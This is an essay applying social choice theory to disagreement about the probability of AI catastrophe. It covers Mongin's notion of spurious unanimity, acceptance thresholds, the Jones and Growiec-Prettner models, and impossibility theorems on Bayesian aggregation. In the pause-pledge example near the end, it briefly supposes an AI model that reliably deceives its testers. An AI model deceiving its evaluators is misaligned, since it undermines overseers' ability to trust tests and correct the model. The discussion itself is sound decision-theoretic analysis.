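# Spurious unanimity when people disagree about the probability of AI catastrophe

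## Accepting or refusing a risk of AI catastrophe: probabilities, values and unanimous choice

Spurious unanimity occurs when people agree on which of two acts is better, but for conflicting reasons. The term comes from social choice theory, the part of economics and philosophy that studies how individual judgements might combine into a group judgement. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015), the economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin argued that such agreement gives a group no reason to do what its members agree on. He wrote the paper in 1997, and it influenced much later work before it was published.

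Many people expect large benefits from advanced artificial intelligence, and many also see some chance that it ends in catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Two people can both favour going ahead, one because she thinks catastrophe very unlikely, the other because he thinks it fairly likely but minds it less or values the benefits more. Whether their agreement should count for anything is a general question about beliefs and values, and stating it requires a few terms from decision theory.

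### States, outcomes and acts

A state is a way the world may turn out to be. An outcome is what people end up with. An act assigns an outcome to every state. For the AI gamble, two states and two acts are enough:

| | Advanced AI would turn out well | Advanced AI would end in catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Build advanced AI | The benefits of AI | Catastrophe |
| Do not build | Life without advanced AI | Life without advanced AI |

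The column headings use "would" because the second state is one in which AI ends in catastrophe *if* someone builds it. A person who refuses the gamble therefore gets the same outcome in both columns and never learns which state was true.

People differ in how likely they think each state is and in how much they value each outcome. Under the rule of subjective expected utility, a person ranks acts by the average of their own utilities, weighted by their own probabilities. The statistician Leonard Savage showed in 1954 that anyone whose preferences among acts meet certain consistency conditions behaves as if following this rule. Those preferences determine the person's probabilities exactly, but their utilities only up to a choice of zero and unit, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit for temperature. Mongin points out that, within this theory, a person can defend a ranking of acts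 only by appeal to probabilities or utilities.

### The acceptance threshold

Call a person's probability that building advanced AI ends in catastrophe their *doom estimate*, and write it *p*. Since the zero of utility is free, put it at life without advanced AI. The good AI outcome then has utility *g*, the gain, and catastrophe has utility −*L*, where *L* is the loss. Building has an expected utility of

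(1 − *p*)*g* − *pL* = *g* − *p*(*g* + *L*)

and not building has an expected utility of zero. So the person accepts the gamble when

*p* < *g*/(*g* + *L*).

The fraction on the right is the *acceptance threshold*, the highest doom estimate at which someone with these values would still accept. It depends only on the ratio of loss to gain. The threshold is 1% for someone who thinks the loss is 99 times as large as the gain, and 50% for someone who thinks they are equal. The sum *g* + *L* is the *stake*, the utility distance between the good outcome and catastrophe. The expected gain from building is the stake multiplied by the amount by which the threshold exceeds the doom estimate.

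Someone who says "I accept" therefore reveals only that their doom estimate is below their threshold, either because the estimate is low or because the threshold is high. People confuse the two numbers in practice. In his 2023 blog post *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described readers doing this with his own numbers. He had written that his "Faust parameter", the risk of existential catastrophe he would accept in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions, might be as high as 0.02. Some readers took this for his doom estimate, and one asked him why it was so low. At the time, he also put the probability that the race to build generative AI plays a central part in human extinction at about 2%, but the match was a coincidence, since bad news from an AI laboratory would raise his estimate without changing his Faust parameter.

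The choice between accepting and refusing leaves out delay, which many people who worry about AI favour. If waiting makes AI safer, a person might refuse today and accept in ten years. The threshold applies to the risk that remains when further waiting is no longer worthwhile.

### How far values move the threshold

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) begins with a very simple case, in which value is measured in years of life for people alive now. Without superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), they have 40 years left on average. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. Success would therefore add 1,360 years and catastrophe would take away 40, so the threshold is 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the same formula would give a third.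 Haggstrom's *Full speed ahead* attributes such high figures to the restriction to people alive today. That restriction is a choice about values, and evidence about how AI systems behave would not settle it.

In the working paper *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), published in a journal as *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones calculated risk thresholds for a society that cares about consumption as well as survival. Without AI, consumption grows at 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption grows at 10% a year, but there is a one-off risk at the start that everyone dies. Jones sets the utility of death at zero, so the loss is the whole value of life without AI, and his cut-off for the risk is the same fraction *g*/(*g* + *L*).

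The result then depends almost entirely on the curvature of utility, a parameter *γ* that governs how fast extra consumption loses its value. At *γ* = 1 (logarithmic utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, however many doublings came before. Above 1, utility has a ceiling. Jones fits the function to the usual American figures, on which a year of life is worth about six years' consumption. With *γ* = 2 and today's consumption counted as 1, this puts a person's utility today at 6 and the ceiling at 7, so even infinite consumption would add only 1. Summed over the future with Jones's discounting, life without AI comes to 325 and life with successful AI to about 342. Success would therefore gain 17 and catastrophe would lose 325, which gives a threshold of 4.9%.

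| Curvature (*γ*) | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption at once | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (nearly logarithmic) | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

The threshold falls from 35% to under 2% down the first column of figures, even though beliefs about the facts and about what AI can do stay the same. The columns with a halved death rate show why hopes for medicine matter so much. Extra years of life do not run into the ceiling as extra consumption does, so halving the death rate raises the gain from 17 to 133 when *γ* = 2.

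Caring more about the future can raise or lower the threshold. When Jones cuts the discount rate in the infinite-consumption case with *γ* = 2, the threshold falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't change death rates, and rises from 30.4% to 91.2% if AI halves them. Jones also observes that poor people should be more willing than rich people to take the risk, because extra consumption is worth more to them.

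*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) reports a similar exercise, where "p(doom)" is common shorthand for someone's estimate of the probability of doom. With 30% growth after AI takes over economic decisions and a 3% discount rate, the paper's planner tolerates a 45% risk of immediate extinction under logarithmic utility. The tolerated risk falls to 0.28% at a utility curvature of 1.5 and to about 0.001% at 2.

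That last figure is thousands of times smaller than Jones's for the same curvature. At a curvature of 2 their utility function is 1 − 1/*C*, where *C* is consumption in multiples of bare subsistence, and their published cut-offs fit a present-day *C* of roughly 47,000. At that level people already have almost all the utility that any amount of consumption could bring, and a year of life is worth about 47,000 years of consumption, compared with six for Jones. The extreme caution therefore comes as much from where the utility scale places death as from the curvature.

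Growiec and Prettner prefer curvature values above 1 because most empirical estimates lie there. But they concede that those estimates describe ordinary individual behaviour, and that it is not obvious how the way people spread consumption over time bears on humanity's willingness to risk extinction. Reasonable people can therefore still hold a wide range of thresholds.

### One probability at a time

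In both models, a single decision-maker holds a single probability. Jones describes a "social planner", and Growiec and Prettner describe a "benevolent" one. In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) gives the decision to a "representative agent" whose baseline extinction risk is 1%.

Changing that one number can reverse the decision. In a simpler model, Jones lets society choose how many years to run an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year. Under logarithmic utility and an extinction risk of 1% a year, the best plan is to run it for 40 years, which raises consumption 55-fold at a total risk of about one in three. At 2% a year, it is best never to switch it on. Jones says he made both figures up.

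People disagree about the probability of AI catastrophe. Growiec and Prettner list doom estimates from below 0.01% (the AI researcher Yann LeCun) to above 95% (the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky). *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers from 1,321 AI researchers ran from 0% to 70%. Because estimates vary so much, Growiec and Prettner decline to pick one and ask what risk a planner would tolerate. That is a sensible way to study thresholds, but it leaves out what a society should do when its members hold different probabilities. Jones's discussion of rich and poor lets people's values differ but not their beliefs, and Growiec and Prettner say it is unclear how differing attitudes to risk would combine across a population.

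### Ada and Ben

A society of two is enough to bring the missing problem back.

| | Doom estimate | Gain | Loss | Stake | Acceptance threshold | Expected gain from building |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1% | 1 | 49 | 50 | 2% | +0.50 |
| Ben | 20% | 3 | 7 | 10 | 30% | +1.00 |

Ada thinks catastrophe would be so bad that she would refuse the gamble at any risk above 2%. She accepts only because she puts the risk at 1%. Ben puts it at 20%, but he accepts because he sets a high value on what AI could bring and regards catastrophe as a bit more than twice as bad as success is good. If Ada adopted Ben's estimate, her expected gain would fall from +0.50 to −9, and she would refuse.

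The thresholds do not depend on the units Ada and Ben use for their utilities, because changing the unit multiplies gain and loss by the same factor. But adding or averaging their utilities requires a common scale. From here on, we assume they have one, so that a unit of Ada's utility counts as much as a unit of Ben's. This is a substantial assumption, and philosophers and economists have long argued over what could justify it.

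The *ex ante Pareto principle*, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, holds that society should prefer one act to another if everyone does, judging by their own beliefs. "Ex ante" means before anyone knows which state is the true one. A stronger version adds that society should be indifferent if everyone is, and should prefer an act if at least one person strictly prefers it and nobody strictly prefers the alternative. Ada and Ben both strictly prefer building, so both versions imply that their society should build, even though averaging their probabilities and, separately, their utilities would favour not building.

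The principle concerns what people prefer, which can differ from what they do or vote for. Mongin gives the example of a candidate who wins every vote even though some voters prefer a rival and are voting tactically. The same gap can easily arise in AI development. Growiec and Prettner note that competition may make political leaders and the heads of AI companies feel forced into the gamble. A company head who builds AI because rivals are building it may well prefer that nobody did, and then the principle does not apply. Ada and Ben are under no such pressure, and each of them, on reflection, prefers a world that builds advanced AI.

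The principle has strong theoretical support when people agree on the probabilities. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, showed that if individuals and society all rank risky prospects by expected utility, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then social utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. His proof takes the probabilities as given and the same for everyone, but Ada and Ben disagree about them.

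## When agreement rests on conflicting reasons

Mongin's objection to the ex ante Pareto principle concerns agreement between people whose underlying views conflict, but it is hard to say whether Ada and Ben disagree in the way he had in mind. Economists and philosophers have developed the objection with examples such as bridges, duels and financial trades, and seem not to have applied it directly to AI. The AI cases below therefore extend their definitions and theorems to new examples.

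### Why a shared preference is not yet a reason

Mongin imagines a social observer, perhaps a policymaker or a moral adviser, who ranks acts on society's behalf. Everyone in the society is rational and can defend their own preferences. His argument has three premises:

1. The observer needs reasons for ranking the unanimously preferred act above the other.
2. People's preferences are not, by themselves, reasons for the observer.
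3. The observer may draw reasons only from people's preferences and from the reasons people have for them.

Most readers will want to resist premise 2. Mongin defends it by distinguishing preferences from things that resemble them. Some preferences are only tastes. If someone would rather read than exercise, that doesn't show that she ought to read or that libraries deserve more money, even if everyone shares her taste. Preferences also differ from benefits, since a smoker may prefer to keep smoking even though stopping would be better for him overall. Mongin suspects that much of the Pareto principle's appeal comes from a different principle, that society should do what makes everyone better off. Ada and Ben illustrate the difference. Both prefer to build, but at most one of their doom estimates can be right, so their preferences cannot settle whether building is good for them.

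Premise 3 expresses the individualism behind the Pareto principle. The observer uses only the values and opinions of society's members.

If preferences are not reasons, the observer must rely on people's reasons for them. Mongin calls unanimity genuine when people share those reasons as well as the preference, and the observer can then adopt the reasons. When unanimity is spurious, the reasons conflict, and choosing between them would require a further principle, which premise 3 rules out. So the observer has no reason to follow the agreement, but also no reason to do the opposite, and might still favour the same act on other grounds.

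A better-known objection to the Pareto principle is an impossibility theorem. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) summarises it as showing that the principle leads to dictatorship when beliefs differ. The theorem assumes that society, like its members, maximises expected utility. Mongin's argument doesn't need that assumption, but it is less precise because it depends on what counts as a conflict of reasons.

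None of this is an argument against democracy. Under the principle of democratic sovereignty, political decisions are legitimate only if they originate in the people. The principle concerns decisions, not preferences, so a candidate whom everyone elects through tactical voting still takes office legitimately. Likewise, a unanimous referendum in favour of building advanced AI might give a government the authority to build it and still not show that building it is the better choice. Mongin grants that conflicting reasons probably cause some problems for democratic sovereignty too, but not enough to call it into question.

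### The bridge

Mongin's main example is a proposed bridge across the river between two countries, L and T. L is poor but has old crafts, gentle farming and a peaceful way of life. T is growing fast and has given up much of its tradition. One group in L expects the bridge to bring a flood of people and products from T, and welcomes this because it wants the old way of life to disappear. The rest of L expects only a trickle of traffic, which would make life a little more convenient and leave the old ways intact. An international organisation will pay for the bridge if everyone in L wants it, and everyone does. Mongin says the organisation should give their agreement no weight.

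The same pattern could arise with AI. Some people might welcome it because they expect it to replace existing ways of working, and others because they expect a handy tool that changes very little.

*Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty* (Mongin and Pivato, 2019) retells the story with an island and a mainland. The islanders expect most of the traffic to flow from the island to the mainland, and prefer this. The mainlanders expect and prefer the reverse. The groups are "twice opposed", in their probabilities and in their utilities, and the two disagreements cancel out, so the groups agree.

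In another variant, Mongin removes the uncertainty. Everyone knows that the bridge will destroy the traditional way of life and make the poor better off. The "cynics" want the first effect and dislike the second, since they expect the poor to become more demanding politically. The "sentimentalists" want the second and regret the first. Both groups favor the bridge on balance, but Mongin still calls their agreement spurious. This is harder to accept, because people who back a political compromise often want different parts of the package, and a buyer and a seller want opposite things from the same trade. Dismissing unanimity whenever people want different things from an act would leave few cases in which it counts. The objection to unanimity is stronger when the agreement depends on contradictory beliefs, because at least one person must then be wrong about the facts.

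### How easily such cases arise

Mongin also shows how to construct spurious agreement between almost any two people who disagree. Take two outcomes, *c* and *c*′, that they rank in opposite ways, and an event *E* that one thinks more likely than not and the other thinks less likely than not. Let act *a* lead to *c* if *E* happens and to *c*′ otherwise, and let act *b* do the reverse. For each person, the expected utility of *a* minus that of *b* is

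(2*P*(*E*) − 1) × (*U*(*c*) − *U*(*c*′)),

where *P* is that person's probability and *U* their utility. Suppose the first person thinks *E* likely and prefers *c*. Then both factors are positive. For the second person both are negative, and so the product is positive again. Both prefer *a*, for exactly opposite reasons.

Any difference in probabilities can produce spurious unanimity, even when both people are on the same side of 50%. Savage's theory assumes that people can divide any possible event into smaller ones, so we can construct an event whose probabilities fall on opposite sides of 50%. Suppose Ada and Ben both think catastrophe unlikely, at 1% and 20%, and both regard the roll of a fair ten-sided die as unrelated to AI. Let *E* be the event that AI would end in catastrophe *or* the die shows a number from 1 to 4. Ada's probability for *E* is 1% plus 40% of the remaining 99%, or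 40.6%. Ben's is 20% plus 40% of the remaining 80%, or 52%. If they rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways, they will spuriously agree about a suitable bet on *E*.

There are infinitely many cases of spurious unanimity, but most are artificial. Savage's theory counts every assignment of outcomes to states as an act, including acts nobody could carry out, and Mongin and Pivato acknowledge that their own framework similarly ignores feasibility. Constructing such cases is enough to refute the Pareto principle as a fully general rule, but it doesn't show how often real agreements about AI are spurious.

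### A duel and an AI race

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, give a simpler example. Two gentlemen agree to fight a duel to the death, though either could back out. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to no duel and −5 to losing. A man who thinks he will win with probability *q* expects

*q* − 5(1 − *q*) = 6*q* − 5,

which is positive only if *q* is above 5/6, or about 83%. Both men want to fight, so each must be at least that confident. Since only one of them can win, they cannot both be right to be so confident.

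No shared belief would make both of them want the duel. If they agreed on the first man's chance of winning, whatever it was, their expected utilities would add up to −4, so at least one would rather stay at home. Gilboa and colleagues argue only that society should not use the agreement to justify the duel, without arguing that the duel should not take place. Mongin and Pivato point out that the bridge is a public good and the duel a private transaction. Someone might therefore think that society should let adults risk their own lives in duels without thinking that the duel makes the world better.

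Fleurbaey (2020), in *Philippe Mongin 1950–2020*, illustrates spurious unanimity with two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident of winning. A race between two powers to build advanced AI could have the same structure. Suppose each power assigns a utility of 1 to winning the race, 0 to mutual restraint and −5 to losing, and puts its own chance of winning at 90%. Each then expects a utility of 0.4 from racing and prefers it to mutual restraint. If both thought the chances were even, each would expect −2.

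The two powers' agreement to race could be just as spurious even if they agreed about the risk of catastrophe. Suppose both put the probability that the race ends in catastrophe at 5%, and both consider catastrophe as bad as losing. Each might still give itself a 90% chance of winning and its rival a 5% chance, and so still expect +0.4.

The example works only if both powers prefer a race to mutual restraint, rather than racing only because they fear being left behind. The "everyone" in the Pareto principle arguably also includes the rest of the world, which would share in any catastrophe.

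Even people with identical beliefs can agree for conflicting reasons if those beliefs are imprecise. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) gives an example in which two politicians, Ann and Bob, consider a reform. Ann would get 30 from it in one state and −70 in the other, and Bob the reverse. The status quo gives both of them 0. Both regard every probability from 20% to 80% as plausible for each state. Neither will call the status quo at least as good as the reform, because each would gain in expectation at some plausible probabilities, but Ann's are at one end of the range and Bob's are at the other. The average of their utilities under the reform is −20 in both states, so a society that treated their shared hesitation as a reason not to favour the status quo would be mistaken. Two AI powers would be in the same position if both regarded any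 chance of victory from 10% to 90% as plausible.

### When everyone ranks the outcomes alike

Unlike duellists, who want opposite things, Ada and Ben both rank the benefits of AI above life without it, and life without it above catastrophe. But their values still differ, because they would accept different levels of risk. If both faced a gamble with an agreed 10% risk of catastrophe, Ben would take it, because his threshold is 30%, and Ada would refuse, because hers is 2%. Kurata and Nakamura discuss a version of the Pareto principle, from earlier work by Danan and colleagues, that applies only when people have common tastes about the relevant outcomes. Ada and Ben don't meet this condition, because common tastes in this sense require more than a common ranking.

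That difference is enough to produce a reversal that the decision theorist Howard Raiffa described in his 1968 book *Decision Analysis*. Raiffa imagined a decision-maker consulting a panel of experts, each of whom supplies probabilities and utilities. All the experts may prefer one act while their average probabilities and utilities favour another. According to Gilboa and colleagues, Raiffa thought the averages should prevail. *Assessment of Group Preferences and Group Uncertainty for Decision Making* (Seaver, 1976) quotes Raiffa's report of Richard Zeckhauser's theorem that any way of combining probabilities and utilities separately will sometimes conflict with a unanimous choice unless one person dictates the result.

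*Agents in Discord. On Preference Aggregation under Uncertainty*, by Metschl, gives a numerical version. One person expects 4.4 from act *x* and 5.0 from act *y*, and the other expects 4.1 and 6.9, so both prefer *y*. After averaging, *x* is worth 6 and *y* only 4.45. The two people in that example want different acts in each state, much like the duellists, but the same reversal occurs with Ada and Ben, who don't want opposite things.

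The average of their doom estimates is 10.5%. Their gains add up to 4, and their stakes to 60.

| | Expected gain at own doom estimate | Expected gain at 10.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | +0.50 | −4.25 |
| Ben | +1.00 | +1.95 |
| Sum | +1.50 | −2.30 |

Ada and Ben both accept the gamble, but averaging their probabilities and summing their utilities leads to rejecting it. With summed utilities, the gamble is worth taking only if the risk is below 4/60, or 6.7%, even though Ben alone would accept up to 30%. Ada has five times as much at stake as Ben, so her caution dominates the sum, but averaging gives his pessimism half the weight in the probability and applies it to her stake.

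The same calculation works for any number of people. Let person *i* have doom estimate *p*ᵢ, gain *g*ᵢ and stake *S*ᵢ, so that their expected gain from building is *g*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ*S*ᵢ. Write *p̄* for the average doom estimate and *S̄* for the average stake. The sum of the individual expected gains minus the averaged verdict is

Σ(*g*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ*S*ᵢ) − (Σ*g*ᵢ − *p̄*Σ*S*ᵢ) = *p̄*Σ*S*ᵢ − Σ*p*ᵢ*S*ᵢ = −*n* Cov(*p*, *S*),

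where *n* is the number of people and Cov(*p*, *S*) is the covariance of doom estimate and stake, the average of (*p*ᵢ − *p̄*)(*S*ᵢ − *S̄*). The gap is therefore the number of people times the covariance, with a minus sign. When the people with the higher doom estimates have the smaller stakes, the covariance is negative, and the averaged verdict is less favourable to building than the individual ones. When the more worried people have more at stake, it is more favourable. For Ada and Ben the covariance is −1.9, so the gap is 2 × 1.9 = 3.80, the difference between +1.50 and −2.30.

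If everyone has the same doom estimate or the same stake, the covariance is zero and there is no reversal. But stakes depend on how we compare one person's utility with another's, so the conflict between unanimity and averaging depends on the common scale we assumed for Ada and Ben. If a unit of Ben's utility counted for five of Ada's, his gain would become 15 and his loss 35, giving him the same stake as Ada. Averaging would then favour building by 5.50, the sum of the gains they each expect. Averaging starts to favour building once one of Ben's units counts for more than about 2.2 of Ada's.

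Changing the scale does nothing to Ada's and Ben's reasons, though, and spuriousness is supposed to be about reasons. Mongin gives different answers about them in different places. He suggests, tentatively, that unanimity binds the observer if and only if people agree on the rankings of probabilities and of utilities behind it. Ada and Ben pass this test, because both think that AI is more likely to turn out well than to end in catastrophe, and both rank the outcomes in the same order. Nor are they twice opposed. (Mongin goes on to reject the test for another reason, an urn example in which people agree on a probability only because each lacks information the other has.)

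The test uses a 50% threshold because that is the threshold in his two-person construction, in which two acts swap the same two outcomes. In the AI gamble, the relevant risk thresholds are instead 2% for Ada and 30% for Ben.

Mongin's underlying argument leads to a different answer. Ada supports building because she thinks the risk is tiny, and Ben supports it because he thinks even a 20% risk is worth taking. An observer cannot accept both reasons, so by premises 1 to 3 the agreement is spurious. This seems the better reading because it follows Mongin's argument rather than a formula he offered only tentatively.

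Small differences in probability need not count as conflicts. Metschl describes a proposal by the philosopher Isaac Levi in which people keep their own utilities but try out everyone else's probabilities. A preference is robust if it stays the same under all of them. Ben's preference is robust, but Ada's is not, because it changes at Ben's 20%. If he had said 1.5%, hers would have stayed the same, and their reasons would have differed without conflicting. Their agreement is still a milder case than the duellists', because both would choose to build if they shared any doom estimate below 2%. It therefore satisfies a more lenient condition called no-betting Pareto dominance, which the duel fails.

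Metschl doubts that Raiffa's panel and the duel are the same kind of case. Society can form its own view of a duel, but Raiffa's decision-maker has no opinion apart from the experts', and so has less to replace their unanimous advice with. A government with its own evidence about AI risk is better placed to set aside a spurious agreement than one that relies entirely on its advisers.

### Unanimous refusal

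People can also refuse a gamble for conflicting reasons. Cleo sees a fairly large gain from AI but a much larger loss from catastrophe. Dev sees almost no gain and has less at stake overall.

| | Doom estimate | Gain | Loss | Stake | Acceptance threshold | Expected gain from building |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleo | 5% | 2 | 48 | 50 | 4% | −0.50 |
| Dev | 1% | 0.05 | 9.95 | 10 | 0.5% | −0.05 |

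Cleo and Dev both refuse. Their average doom estimate is 3%, and at that risk their summed utilities give 2.05 − 0.03 × 60 = +0.25, so averaging favors accepting. Cleo is more worried and has more at stake, so the covariance between doom estimates and stakes is positive. At 3% she would accept, and her stake is large enough that her expected gain exceeds Dev's expected loss.

Whether this agreement is spurious depends on the same choice as before. Cleo thinks the prize is worthwhile but refuses because she thinks the risk is too high. Dev thinks the risk is low but refuses because the prize seems negligible. Cleo would accept if she shared Dev's estimate of the risk. Anyone who dismisses Ada and Ben's acceptance as spurious should therefore say the same of Cleo and Dev's refusal, so the argument has no built-in bias towards caution.

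Raiffa's reversal is less symmetric. If everyone has the same gain *g*, averaging can overturn a unanimous acceptance but never a unanimous refusal. When everyone refuses, each person's *p*ᵢ*S*ᵢ is above *g*. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average doom estimate times the average stake must then also be above *g*, so the averages also favor refusal. The reversal for Cleo and Dev depends on her gain being 40 times his.

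In *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, Nehring (2005) describes two people with identical utilities who both decline an investment for conflicting reasons. The investment returns ten times their money if two independent conditions are met and nothing otherwise, so it is worth making if the chance of success is above 10%. One investor gives the two conditions probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the other gives them 10% and 90%, so both arrive at 9% and decline. Averaging their views on each condition separately gives 50% and 50%, hence a 25% chance of success and a decision to invest. Two people who estimate the probability of AI catastrophe by multiplying the probabilities of several steps could likewise reach the same final figure while disagreeing about every step. Their agreement is spurious if the steps count among their reasons, but not if only the final figure does. Mongin concedes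 that the diagnosis depends on where one draws such lines.

Nehring's verdict depends on whose money it is. If the investors are risking their own, he thinks their unanimous refusal should normally stand, even when each knows exactly what the other believes. Two people can disagree without either being irrational, and people may have a right to make their own mistakes. This directly challenges Mongin's premise 2, because it gives people's preferences authority over their own affairs whatever the reasons behind them. If the two are trustees investing for a child, Nehring thinks their preferences don't count in themselves. Their opinions are only evidence about what would be best for the child, and a group judgement based on that evidence may overrule them.

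The AI gamble partly resembles both situations. Like the investors, Ada and Ben bear the risk themselves, in this case to their lives, but nobody can take this gamble for themselves alone. Ministers and company heads who decide for others look more like trustees.

### Agreeing on a rule

People can also agree on a rule because they expect different things from it. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (Nakada, Nitzan and Ui, 2025) gives the example of a group choosing how to vote on an amendment. Supporters and opponents each believe that more than two-thirds of voters are on their side. Everyone accepts a proposal to require a two-thirds majority, because everyone expects to win.

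The opponents are more confident than they need to be, since just over a third of the votes would block the amendment. But even if they were less confident, the two sides' beliefs would conflict, because two-thirds of voters cannot support the amendment while more than a third oppose it. The unanimity is spurious on any reading of Mongin, because the two sides want and expect opposite results, as in his two-person construction. Here the event *E* is that at least two-thirds of voters support the amendment.

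Fay and Hugo both support a pledge to pause AI development if a particular danger sign appears, such as a model that reliably deceives its testers. Fay thinks there is an 80% chance that the sign will appear, and she values a pause in that case at 10, so the pledge is worth 8 to her. Hugo would regard a pause as a loss of 10 even if the sign did appear, but he puts the chance of that at 5% and thinks the pledge would win public goodwill worth 1. His expected gain is 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. He supports the pledge only because he doesn't expect it to cause the pause that Fay wants and expects.

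They disagree about both the probabilities and the values at stake, so their agreement is as spurious as the duellists'. It is also fragile, because Hugo's support will weaken just when the pledge starts to matter. If the sign appears, he will already have had the goodwill and will face a loss of 10, so he will have strong reason to argue that the sign was ambiguous or the pledge badly worded.

Suppose instead that Hugo still thinks the sign very unlikely, but agrees with Fay that a pause would be right if it appeared. They still disagree about whether the sign is more likely than not, so they would fail Mongin's tentative test if it were applied literally. But they could exchange probabilities and both would still support the pledge, because they agree about what should happen in each state. For the purposes of Mongin's argument, their agreement is genuine. The drafters of a pledge could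 find out which view Hugo holds by asking him, before anyone signs, what he would want to happen if the sign appeared tomorrow.

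## Why society cannot honour every unanimous preference and keep one set of beliefs

To rank acts by expected utility, a society needs one probability for each state and one utility for each outcome. Theorems from 1979 onwards show that when people differ in both their probabilities and their utilities, a society that ranks acts this way cannot also honour all their unanimous preferences, as the ex ante Pareto principle requires, unless it adopts one member's preferences wholesale. A society willing to accept spurious agreement, in which people agree for conflicting reasons, would still face this problem.

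### Two bicycles

Small private prizes are enough to produce the contradiction. Suppose that nobody is going to build advanced AI, that Ada would like a new bicycle, and that Ben doesn't care whether she gets one. One act gives her the bicycle if AI would have ended in catastrophe, and another gives it to her if a fair ten-sided die shows a 1. Ada thinks the probability of catastrophe is 1%, so she prefers the die. Ben is indifferent. The stronger version of the Pareto principle then requires society to prefer the die. If society ranks acts by expected utility, it must therefore assign catastrophe a probability below 10%.

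Now suppose the bicycle is for Ben. He puts the probability of catastrophe at 20%, so he would rather bet on catastrophe than on the die, and this time Ada is indifferent. Society must share Ben's preference, so it must put the probability of catastrophe above 10%.

The principle concerns only what people prefer, so it doesn't matter that nobody could ever settle the bets on AI. Society could use Ada's estimate for Ada's bicycle and Ben's for Ben's, since neither bicycle is anyone else's business, but it would then have no estimate of its own of the probability of catastrophe. It would be unclear whose estimate to use for a decision that affects them both.

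### The theorems of 1979, 1989 and 1995

Economists had noticed the problem by the early 1970s, in models of markets with strong assumptions about what people consume. The first general theorem came from Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*. They considered procedures that give a group one set of beliefs and one set of values, and they made three demands:

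- The group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs, and its values only on its members' values.
- If the members all hold the same beliefs, the group holds them too.
- The group never chooses an act when everyone would prefer another.

They proved that the only procedures that meet all the demands are dictatorial, with the group always adopting the same person's beliefs. Averaging Ada's and Ben's beliefs, for instance, fails the third demand, and the first demand rules out adjusting the average to suit their values.

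Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish reached a related result in 1989 without requiring a procedure for combining preferences. They took two people's preferences as given and asked whether any compromise between them could respect the preferences they shared and still follow expected utility. Their *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities* (1991) extended the result to people whose utilities vary with the state.

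Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian aggregation*, also took preferences as given, but allowed any number of people and worked within Savage's theory. He showed that the outcome depends on how much unanimity society has to respect. For two people the results are simple, and Mongin, in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, states them for a pair with different probabilities and with utilities that are neither equivalent nor exactly opposed:

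| What society must respect | What follows |
|---|---|
| Unanimous indifference | Society has one person's preferences, or the exact reverse of them |
| Unanimous strict preference | Society has one person's preferences |
| The stronger version of the Pareto principle | No coherent social ranking exists |

In this theorem, a dictator is only someone whose preferences coincide with society's. The theorem holds everyone's preferences fixed, so it does not show whether society's preferences would change if that person's did.

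The last row rules out even a dictator. Suppose society had Ada's preferences. Ada would be indifferent between taking and refusing a gamble with a known 2% risk of catastrophe, because 2% is her acceptance threshold. Ben would want to take it. The stronger principle requires society to want to take it too, but a society with Ada's preferences is indifferent.

### Why the sum does not factor

The first of the proof's two stages shows that unanimity forces society to evaluate acts by a weighted sum of its members' expected utilities. If society must be indifferent whenever everyone is, its evaluation of an act can depend only on the expected utilities that its members assign to that act. Tossing a coin between two acts averages each member's expected utilities for them, and it averages society's evaluations in the same way, so society's evaluation must be a linear function of its members'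 expected utilities. This stage follows Harsanyi's reasoning and does not require people to share the same probabilities.

Person *i* assigns probability *p*ᵢ(*s*) to state *s* and utility *u*ᵢ(*c*) to outcome *c*, and has weight *a*ᵢ. Everyone's utility scale has its zero at life without advanced AI. If an act leads to *c* in state *s* and to life without advanced AI in every other state, its social value is the sum of *a*ᵢ*p*ᵢ(*s*)*u*ᵢ(*c*) over all members.

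In the second stage, society also has a single probability *p* and a single utility *u*, so that the same act is worth *p*(*s*)*u*(*c*). Hence, for every state and every outcome,

*p*(*s*)*u*(*c*) = Σ*a*ᵢ*p*ᵢ(*s*)*u*ᵢ(*c*).

Adding this up over the states gives *u*(*c*) = Σ*a*ᵢ*u*ᵢ(*c*), because probabilities sum to one. Putting that back into the equation gives

Σ*a*ᵢ(*p*(*s*) − *p*ᵢ(*s*))*u*ᵢ(*c*) = 0.

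If nobody's utilities are a combination of other people's, the terms cannot cancel, so each must be zero. Everyone with a non-zero weight must then have the same probabilities as society. If no two people have the same probabilities, only one person can have a non-zero weight.

Ada and Ben need just two of these equations. Let *p* be society's doom estimate, and let *a* and *b* be their weights. The good AI outcome is worth 1 to Ada and 3 to Ben, so

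*a*(*p* − 0.01) + 3*b*(*p* − 0.20) = 0.

Catastrophe costs them 49 and 7, so

49*a*(*p* − 0.01) + 7*b*(*p* − 0.20) = 0.

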